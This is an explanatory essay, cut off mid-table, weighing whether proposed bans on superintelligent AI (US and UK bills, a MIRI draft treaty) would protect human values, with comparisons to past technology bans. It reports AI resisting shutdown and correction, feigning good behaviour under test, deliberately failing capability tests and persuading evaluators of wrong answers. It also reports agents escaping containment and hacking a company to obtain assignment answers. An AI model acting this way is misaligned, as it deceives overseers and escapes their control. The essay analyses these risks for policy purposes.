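# Would a Global Ban on Superintelligent AI Be Enough to Prevent the Loss of What People Value?

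## What a ban on superintelligence is for, and what counts as value loss

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would be substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to running a company or winning over voters. A ban would legally prohibit developing it, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Scientists, campaigners and some legislators have called for one, mostly because nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control. Whether a ban would be enough to protect what people value depends on both what it removes and what it leaves in place.

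### Terms

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of superintelligence as any mind that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes it among many competing definitions of machine intelligence. According to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, the drafters of the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, meant AI that outperforms "all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Read literally, that excludes a system that beats every human at science, hacking and persuasion but does badly at some ordinary mental task.

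Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at about the human level across all cognitive domains. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses one well-educated adult as the standard and scores models on ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, memory and speed. Other researchers require AGI to match an expert in every field, which brings it close to superintelligence. The boundary between the two is blurred, so a law that bans superintelligence but permits AGI has to define that boundary.

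The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines alignment as a model's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and misalignment as its tendency to use them in ways that conflict with those. It adds that the humans may be the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole. A model that is aligned with the company that built it can therefore be misaligned with everyone else.

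### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety protocols, but the laboratories did not pause. That May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* treats the 2025 statement as a successor to such letters.

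In 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence with the announcement *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public strongly supported it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the statement called for a global ban and no longer for a temporary pause. A six-month pause ends on a fixed date regardless of what anyone has learned by then, whereas a prohibition with an exit condition (something that must be true before governments lift it) puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence.

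### Why supporters expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, made the case for a ban in *The Problem* (2025). Its argument is roughly as follows.

1. Progress will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went in about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to a machine is far easier than enlarging a brain.
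2. A system able to finish long and difficult projects will behave as though it had goals. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish. It bears its opponent no ill will, yet whatever the opponent plays, its next moves lead back towards a win.
3. Developers cannot reliably choose what those goals are. They design a learning algorithm, and the algorithm produces a network whose workings they cannot read. Training rewards outward behaviour, and many different inner aims can produce the same behaviour for as long as training lasts.
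4. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. A very capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to resist correction and shutdown, and to compete with people for energy, materials and control.
5. Developers get one critical try. Tests in which a system has no real chance of taking over reveal little about its behaviour once it has one, and a failure at that point is beyond repair.

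MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively soon. It wants a worldwide halt until superintelligence can be aligned, which it thinks could take generations of researchers.

The steps are not equally well supported. Many examples support the claim that there is no ceiling at the human level. The claim about goals relies heavily on an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that stopped serving them well once they invented junk food. Evolution, however, had no engineers to inspect and correct its work along the way, and MIRI itself grants that machine learning is much less random than natural selection. Whether there is only "one critical try" depends on how much developers can learn from weaker systems. If the failures that matter appear early, in models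 too weak to do lasting harm, developers get many tries. MIRI replies that many of the relevant problems do not naturally arise at safe levels of capability, and that a system clever enough to bide its time would look well behaved until it no longer had to.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Humans would lose control only if an AI system had sufficient capabilities, had a propensity to use them against human control, and were deployed in a way that gave it the opportunity. A ban on superintelligence would act directly on capabilities and only indirectly on the other two conditions.

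The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), separates the control problem (getting an AI to behave as its makers intend) from the coordination problem (getting companies and countries not to take reckless risks or abuse the power of AI). He argues that if the world solved coordination perfectly, it would not strictly need to solve control, because everyone could refrain from dangerous experiments. A ban tries to solve coordination rather than relying on more research to solve the technical problem of control. Both problems are unsolved, but coordination is a political problem, and governments have at least some experience with it.

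Bengio also gives a reason to doubt that the danger begins only at superintelligence. An AI that only matched the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and speed up further progress enormously. Anthony Aguirre, whose work *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews, places the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which need not be better than everyone at everything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people may also lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it, so this route doesn't require superintelligence either.

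### What counts as value loss

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He sorts such catastrophes by the kind of future they lock in: a world without humans, a world where civilisation has permanently collapsed, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. Convergence Analysis points out in *Are existential risks just about humanity* that Ord's "humanity" is not meant to exclude animals, the environment or whatever beings come after *Homo sapiens*.

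Bostrom had offered a finer division in 2013, with four classes based on the idea of technological maturity. He used that term for roughly the point at which a civilisation has most of the productive power and control over nature that it could ever feasibly get.

- Human extinction: people die out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: people survive but never reach it, whether because civilisation collapses and does not recover or because progress levels off for good.
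- Flawed realisation: people reach maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irreversibly flawed, for example under a regime that uses its power to keep most people miserable.
- Subsequent ruination: people reach maturity with good prospects and later wreck them.

A ban on superintelligence might prevent extinction without preventing value loss, meaning the permanent loss of most of the good the future could have held. A world full of people, even a peaceful one, could still count as stagnation or flawed realisation. Stagnation is an awkward problem for the ban's supporters, because a ban that nobody ever lifts might cause it.

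Such a loss need not look like a disaster at the time. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord as saying that a climate catastrophe is happening now if present actions all but guarantee the harm, even if that harm is centuries away. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that if an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that one had occurred, because the regime might yet fall.

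People also disagree about which values count. On a "totalist" view, the value of the future is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, so a small and short future is a vast loss even if each life in it goes well. It is less clear how bad extinction would be on "person-affecting" views, which tie what is good to what is good for particular people. Anyone who gives strong priority to reducing suffering may not think early extinction is bad, and some writers welcome it for the sake of other animals. Greaves notes that even people who deny that extinction would be enormously bad are likely to count a permanent, technologically enabled tyranny as a catastrophe. Opinion is also divided on replacement by machines, which Greaves thinks need not be a catastrophe if the successors have what made humans matter, or at least create large numbers of beings whose lives go well. A totalist who hopes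 for settlements across the galaxy will judge a ban that brings a thousand-year delay or a permanent limit on technology very differently from someone whose main concern is that people now alive are free and safe.

### Four kinds of drift

Much of the worry about the AI that a ban would still permit is about drift, in which values or behaviour move away from what people intended. Writers use "drift" for at least four things that have different causes.

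Drift within training happens while a model is learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways it can happen. First, the objective may be a poor stand-in for what developers want. In one experiment, training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without improving the answers. Second, the model may learn the wrong thing from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

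Drift across model generations can happen because developers use existing models to write or grade training material for new ones. A small flaw in one model can pass to its successor, and perhaps grow, unless somebody notices and corrects it.

A model that passed every test at release can still drift during use. Long conversations, saved notes or further training on users' data can change how it behaves.

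Drift across a population of agents involves many AI systems that interact with one another. They may collude, or all fail in the same way at once, though Bengio, Clare and their co-authors found in February 2026 that the evidence on this was still limited. A population can also drift without any single agent changing, if firms keep the agents that earn the most and retire the others.

A ban on all training would end drift within training and across generations, as well as the drift during use that comes from further training on users' data. Long conversations, saved notes and changes in the mix of agents could still shift behaviour as long as people kept running existing models. A ban on only the largest training runs would still allow all of these kinds of drift.

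### What "enough" requires

For a ban to be enough, three conditions have to be met.

1. The ban holds: nobody, anywhere, builds superintelligence while it would still be uncontrollable.
2. Permitted AI, meaning the systems people may still run, train or improve, causes no comparable loss. That rules out takeover by a weaker system, catastrophic misuse, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.
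3. The world that remains keeps its potential, or realises it later.

Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has an 80% chance of being met if the ones before it are met. The chance that all three are met is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%. For the overall chance to be 80%, each condition would need a chance of about 93%.

The phrase "given that those before it have been" makes each figure conditional on the earlier ones. The second figure is the chance that permitted AI does no comparable harm in a world that has already managed to enforce a global ban. Such a world might be unusually good at governing technology, which would raise the second figure. It might also have given its governments sweeping powers of surveillance, which could lower the third. Multiplying three figures estimated without regard to one another would therefore give the wrong answer.

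As an estimate of the chance of a good future, 51% leaves out cases where the ban fails but superintelligence turns out well. If we generously assume that survival brings a good future, someone who thinks superintelligence is 90% likely to cause extinction would add two percentage points for these cases, giving 53% with a ban and 10% without one. Someone who puts the danger at 10% would add 18 points, giving 69% with a ban and 90% without one. The first person should therefore want a ban and the second should not, even though they agree on how well it would work and that it is far from certain to be enough.

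### What the evidence can settle

The texts of bills and draft treaties can only partly show whether a ban would hold. They show what would be forbidden and what would not be covered, but not whether any government would enforce the rules. Earlier technology bans provide some evidence about enforcement, but the record is short, and few of those technologies could be copied as a computer file.

There is much more evidence about permitted AI. Measurements of progress show what models can do and how fast that is changing, but they are less useful for judging danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Experiments on trained models can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes what causes it, but rarely how often it would happen outside the laboratory. Models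 also now regularly recognise test prompts as tests (evaluation awareness), which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Comparisons of successive models show a trend in whatever the testers chose to measure, but they cannot establish that the trend will continue in much stronger systems.

Nobody has data about the world that would remain after a ban. Theoretical arguments can address systems and societies that do not exist yet, but they are only as good as their premises. Cost-benefit calculations mainly help identify which assumption determines the verdict, as the 90% and 10% estimates of extinction did above. A detailed scenario can reveal a step missing from a plan, such as who inspects the data centres in a country that refuses to sign, but each added detail makes the scenario less likely to come true as written.

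## What the proposed bans would forbid and what they would leave

No country has yet banned superintelligence. Proposals to ban it range from a one-sentence statement that anyone can sign to a draft treaty that would limit how many computer chips people may keep in one place. They also differ widely in how much AI they would leave in use.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) would ban only AI that would "significantly outperform" all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was scientific consensus and public support for lifting it. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people had signed the statement by late 2025, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

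AI weaker than superintelligence, including AGI, would stay legal. The Future of Life Institute contrasts superintelligence with AI tools, which it thinks could help people flourish and solve pressing problems.

The statement is too short to work as a law. It has no penalties or inspectors, and it names nobody to judge whether scientists agree. If 70% of AI researchers thought a method was safe and 30% thought it would kill everyone, some governments would call that a consensus and others would not. The shortness probably helped the campaign, because people who disagree about chip limits or prison terms can all sign it.

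### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the bill's aim as stopping "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Sanders also pointed to a recent incident, recounted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Much of the bill concerns AI that, like those agents, is not superintelligent.

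The Sanders bill's central provision is a permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or a system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. The first definition seems to have narrowed during September. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day the sponsors introduced the bill, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the test was whether a system "exceeds" human performance.

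The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside their own company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first trait as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is hacking into computers by getting around restrictions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

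The word "possess" makes this part unusually broad because it also covers copies that people have already downloaded, which a law against training new models would let them keep running.

Finally, the bill pauses work on "advanced AI", which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and they would have to submit plans before developing it and get approval before releasing it to the public. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and having the new staff write weak rules.

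Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The department would monitor frontier systems for as long as they exist, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements.

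Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Casar has since suggested a smaller measure. In November 2026 he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. This is a process in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. A day earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Casar told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement would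 be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which, as Reason notes, uses the term once and never defines it.

A definition would be hard to write, because AI can help improve AI to many different degrees. An engineer might ask a chatbot to fix a bug in some training code, or a team of agents might plan, run and judge its own experiments. Wherever Congress drew the line, a narrow ban of this kind would leave existing models in use and let human researchers go on improving them. It would therefore slow progress towards superintelligence without forbidding anyone to build it.

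### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Because the ban includes "operation", it would also cover someone in Britain who privately ran a system built abroad.

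Sobel used a procedure called the Ten Minute Rule, under which MPs outside the government can propose a law in a brief speech. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and the government said this one was not the right approach. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November.

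Most frontier development happens in the United States and China, so a British law would do little directly. Supporters value it mainly as a step towards a treaty. Even an American law would have a limited effect. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

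### The MIRI draft agreement, step by step

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what a global ban might involve in practice. Members of MIRI's technical governance team published the draft in November 2025. The proposed agreement measures training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer, and would work roughly like this.

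1. The United States and China lead a coalition and form the first Executive Council. Each can check independently that the other is complying. Other countries join over time, drawn by benefits such as access to AI infrastructure or pushed by sanctions.
2. The coalition forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
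3. Intelligence agencies and police locate existing AI chips, using supply records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition tracks new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them.
4. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the monitored sites, inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.
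5. Governments ban research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the checks. They interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The authors think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Training runs in the monitored range may use only approved methods.
6. Against countries that refuse to join or break the rules, the coalition uses export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. If those fail, members may take other steps to disrupt the project.

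The upper limit is low by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The draft would forbid anyone from repeating either run. Both fall below the American bill's 10^25 FLOP threshold for advanced AI, so the pause alone would not stop them.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs might achieve half of that in practice. At that rate, a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would do 8 × 10^15 operations a second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, 10^23 in about five months and 10^24 in about four years. Its owner could therefore break the rule on monitored training in secret, but would need years to cross the upper limit. The greater danger is that someone links many small clusters together, which is one reason the authors want to find existing chips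 as well as track new ones.

The research ban is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues describe restricting research as "normally a bad idea". They include it because the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, so a fixed limit on computing would allow steadily stronger models. Other approaches to AI might also need far less computing than today's methods.

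The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are more specific than the "broad scientific consensus" in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but somebody would still have to decide when the world had met them.

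The authors concede that their proposal has substantial drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could expose sensitive information. The enforcement system could also help an authoritarian government, although the authors think the present race carries a greater risk of that.

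They also admit that the agreement might fail. A member state could run a secret project, or a country outside the coalition could go ahead. Because the draft leaves existing chips intact, a country that defied it could move quickly. If the chips and the factories' supply chain were scrapped, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also lose much of the AI they already use. The authors chose the more permissive version as a compromise.

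They judged that the draft would have been technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments had adopted it in 2025, provided that existing models were safe to keep running. They warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people used finished models as well as how they trained new ones. METR's November 2026 estimate suggests that AI is already contributing heavily to AI research at one leading company. A government that adopted the draft today would have to decide whether to let that company's models keep doing this work, and stopping them would require more intrusive checks than those in the draft.

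The politics are also unfavourable. The draft needs the American government to lead, but in September 2026 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington that week. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a ban with Xi, while Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Roll Call quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

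### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Definition or trigger | Acts forbidden | AI still allowed | Enforcement | Exit condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Development | Everything weaker, including AGI | None specified | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Open letter |
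| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | AI that exceeds humans in most domains or could disempower humanity; six precursor traits; 10^25 operations for the pause | Building or deploying superintelligence; developing, possessing, funding or deploying AI with a precursor trait | Smaller systems without precursor traits; larger ones later, with a charter | New federal department, prison, corporate death penalty | None for the ban; the pause ends once the department has staff and rules | Introduced, not passed |
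| Casar's "skinny bill" (US) | AI that designs and builds better AI | Recursive self-improvement | Existing models and progress by human researchers | Casar points to the larger bill | Better control over the technology | Idea for the new Congress |
| Artificial Superintelligence Bill (UK) | "Artificial superintelligence systems" | Development, deployment and operation | AI short of superintelligence | National law; backers also want a treaty | None reported | Government opposed |
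| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Training FLOP, number of chips and type of research | Training above 10^24 FLOP; more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites; research towards superintelligence | Existing models, small or approved training runs, narrow applications | Chip tracking, inspections, sanctions, disruption as a last resort | Proven alignment research, consensus on methods, misuse controls, a monitored global project | Research proposal |

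### Why the definition decides what remains

Small differences in wording can move the line a long way. Three imaginary systems make this easier to see.

- System A matches a good professional at every mental task but surpasses nobody. It is an AGI. The early summary of the American bill would have banned it under "match or exceed". The later definition, "exceeds", would not, and neither would the *Statement on Superintelligence*.
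- System B beats the best humans at seven tasks in ten, including science, programming and persuasion, and is clumsy at the rest. The American definition covers it, because seven in ten is "most". The statement does not.
- System C beats everyone at everything by a wide margin. Both texts would ban it.

A ban on AI that matches humans would stop AGI and leave the world with weaker tools. If the ban covered only AI that far exceeds humans, AGI would remain legal, and a company could run many copies of System A to do AI research. Safety would then depend almost entirely on how those copies behaved and who controlled them. Scher and colleagues see the same danger. Although the title of their agreement refers only to superintelligence, they want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research.

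The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" may therefore have made little practical difference to the American bill. The bill would ban System A for having the first precursor trait, since the system could do the job of a professional AI researcher.

A ban's scope also depends on which humans the law compares AI with. The American definition, as reported, refers to "human" performance without specifying whether that means an average adult or a leading specialist. Some of today's models may already beat an average adult at most written tasks, but they are much further from beating the best person in each field. A court would have to decide which comparison applies, perhaps in a case where the defendant could go to prison.

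The MIRI draft avoids the problem by having inspectors count chips and operations instead of deciding whether a system is superintelligent. This rule is cruder, so it would forbid a large but harmless training run and might allow a small but dangerous one.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues for preventing both AGI and superintelligence and building AI tools instead. He sees the danger in the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, so a system that lacks at least one of them can remain a tool. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be superhuman at that task, but it is neither general nor autonomous. A chatbot that only answers questions is general but has little autonomy. The same chatbot with a bank account, a web browser and a month to finish a project is much closer to what Aguirre wants to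 prevent. His proposal would thus allow superhuman performance in a narrow field but ban some systems that fall short of superintelligence.

The MIRI draft would let people keep using current AI models and would make explicit exceptions for safe, specialised applications such as self-driving cars. The draft is also meant to let beneficial narrow AI keep developing. A hospital could keep its scan-reading software and train a better version if the training run stayed within the limits. A chatbot company could keep its existing model in service but could not train a successor above 10^24 FLOP. Because the draft protects existing models, the models left in use would be more capable the longer signing was delayed.

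Casar likewise says that his bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes that the technology will bring "medical breakthroughs". Most specialised medical models would probably need far fewer than 10^25 operations, so the pause would not cover them. The precursor rule could still apply to some, because it depends on a system's abilities rather than its size. Software that designs new drug molecules may also be able to design poisons, and the bill counts helping to design chemical weapons as a precursor trait.

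### Would the American bill criminalise today's AI?

Reason argues that the proposed ban would cover today's models, citing the sponsors' September press release. The release said that these models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are precursor traits, and a model needs only one to be covered. The criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer who ignored an obvious risk that a model had such a trait could be liable without meaning to break the law.

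Casar replies that the bill leaves much AI alone, which is true of small and specialised systems but not of the leading general models. The reason for having precursor rules gives supporters a better answer. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* points out that a law against causing human extinction would apply too late to be useful. Health and safety law, product liability and export controls already penalise people for creating risky conditions, whether or not harm follows. On this view, the bill covers present-day systems because some are already dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident suggests. The new department could also supervise the removal of a dangerous capability, which might let a company keep the rest of its model.

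That answer justifies regulating some of the precursors on the list, but not all of them. Almost any system that can write a convincing paragraph can deceive somebody. Unless the department set a measurable level for deception, prosecutors could target nearly any chatbot. The essay warns against vague definitions and recommends "crisp thresholds", because companies will otherwise find ways to satisfy the wording while defeating its purpose. Reason's complaint about the drafting is therefore sound, even for someone who wants the strictest possible ban.

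If the bill were broad enough to remove today's most capable models, there would be less permitted AI that could go wrong. But many people would lose products they rely on, which would give them a strong reason to demand the law's repeal.

### Can a law ban something that does not exist?

Superintelligence is hypothetical, but that alone does not stop legislators from banning it. Many countries outlawed human reproductive cloning before anyone had achieved it, and a ban that waited for the first superintelligence would be useless if the ban's supporters are right about the danger. A sceptic may still reasonably doubt that legislators can describe superintelligence well enough to forbid it.

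The harder problem is proving that a system is superintelligent, because nobody has an example from which to design a test. The lawyer's essay argues that nuclear treaties worked by banning concrete precursors, which inspectors could look for without waiting for an explosion. The MIRI draft takes this approach by covering chips and training runs, which already exist. The American bill does so with its 10^25 threshold and, less precisely, its list of traits.

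To convict someone under the proposal's second definition of superintelligence, a prosecutor would have to show that a system could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No laboratory can safely run a full test of that ability, and a system that had it might have good reason to deliberately fail a partial test.

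## How long earlier bans on technologies held, and how much support this one has

A ban on superintelligence would have to survive elections, cheating and commercial pressure, perhaps for decades. Governments have tried to restrain other technologies for that long, with mixed results. Nuclear weapons, biological weapons, cloned or gene-edited children, and nuclear power are especially useful comparisons. How hard each technology was to restrain depended a good deal on how visible the work was, how profitable it could be, how useful it was to an army, and how many people or countries could do it.

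### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four at the time, and more than sixty years later there are nine.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, deserves part of the credit, along with American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan. The treaty let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons in exchange for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these members do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

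Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, depending on the count, and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq signed it and ran a secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

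The military value of nuclear weapons made restraint hard, but most other factors made it easier. Enriching uranium takes a large plant, seismometers detect underground tests, and only a state can afford the whole effort. Warheads also have no consumer market, so no industry loses customers when a government decides against them.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans making and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. The United States had renounced its programme in 1969, partly because such weapons seemed of little use on a battlefield. Germs act slowly, drift with the wind and can infect the attacker's own troops.

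The Soviet Union helped to found the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s it began expanding its weapons programme, hiding much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

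The Soviet biological weapons programme was easy to hide because a fermenter that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccine. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. The treaty has still had some effect, since no government now openly keeps a biological arsenal or defends having one. A similar effect would be little comfort with superintelligence, because a secret system might be dangerous as soon as someone switched it on, whereas the Soviet stockpile could sit unused in a warehouse.

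### Cloned and gene-edited children

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Less than a year later, European countries began signing a protocol against cloning people. The United Nations could not agree on a binding treaty and adopted a non-binding declaration instead in 2005, and the United States never passed a federal ban. Even so, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned human exists, although Chinese researchers reported cloning monkeys in 2018.

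The ban on editing embryos has failed at least once. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had used CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA. A third edited child was born later. Chinese rules already forbade the procedure, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan.

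He Jiankui's team needed little more than a fertility clinic and standard laboratory supplies, and the public learned of the gene-edited twins only after they were born. Nobody has confirmed another case since. Many laboratories could do the same work unnoticed, but they seem to hold back because they have little to gain. No army wants edited babies, there is no legal market for them, and a scientist who makes one can expect disgrace. The ban can also survive an occasional violation, because each one harms a few people at most.

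### Nuclear power

The United States never banned nuclear power, but its federal regulator did not approve construction of any new power reactors for more than thirty years after 1978. The regulator had begun work in 1975, the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979, and utilities cancelled their orders as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began operating commercially in 2023 and 2024, after costing more than twice the original estimate.

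The economist Robin Hanson calls nuclear energy "the classic example" of a change that opponents blocked indefinitely. When a reader of his blog answered with a list of working reactors, including 94 in the United States and 63 in China, Hanson replied that the potential had been "vastly larger". The list does show a limit to this kind of restraint, since American regulators could stall the industry at home but could not stop France or China from building dozens of reactors.

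Another reader objected that Hanson's evidence about the harm from blocking technology comes from regions that stopped while others went ahead. Under a global pause, no country would go ahead and show the others what they were missing. That would probably help a ban last, but it would also make a mistaken ban harder to recognise.

Efforts to restrain nuclear power succeeded even though it was profitable in places, because reactors are huge, conspicuous buildings that take years to finish and that few companies can build. Americans could also get their electricity from coal and gas instead.

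### How superintelligence compares

| Technology | Visibility | Profit | Military value | Who could do it | Result of restraint |
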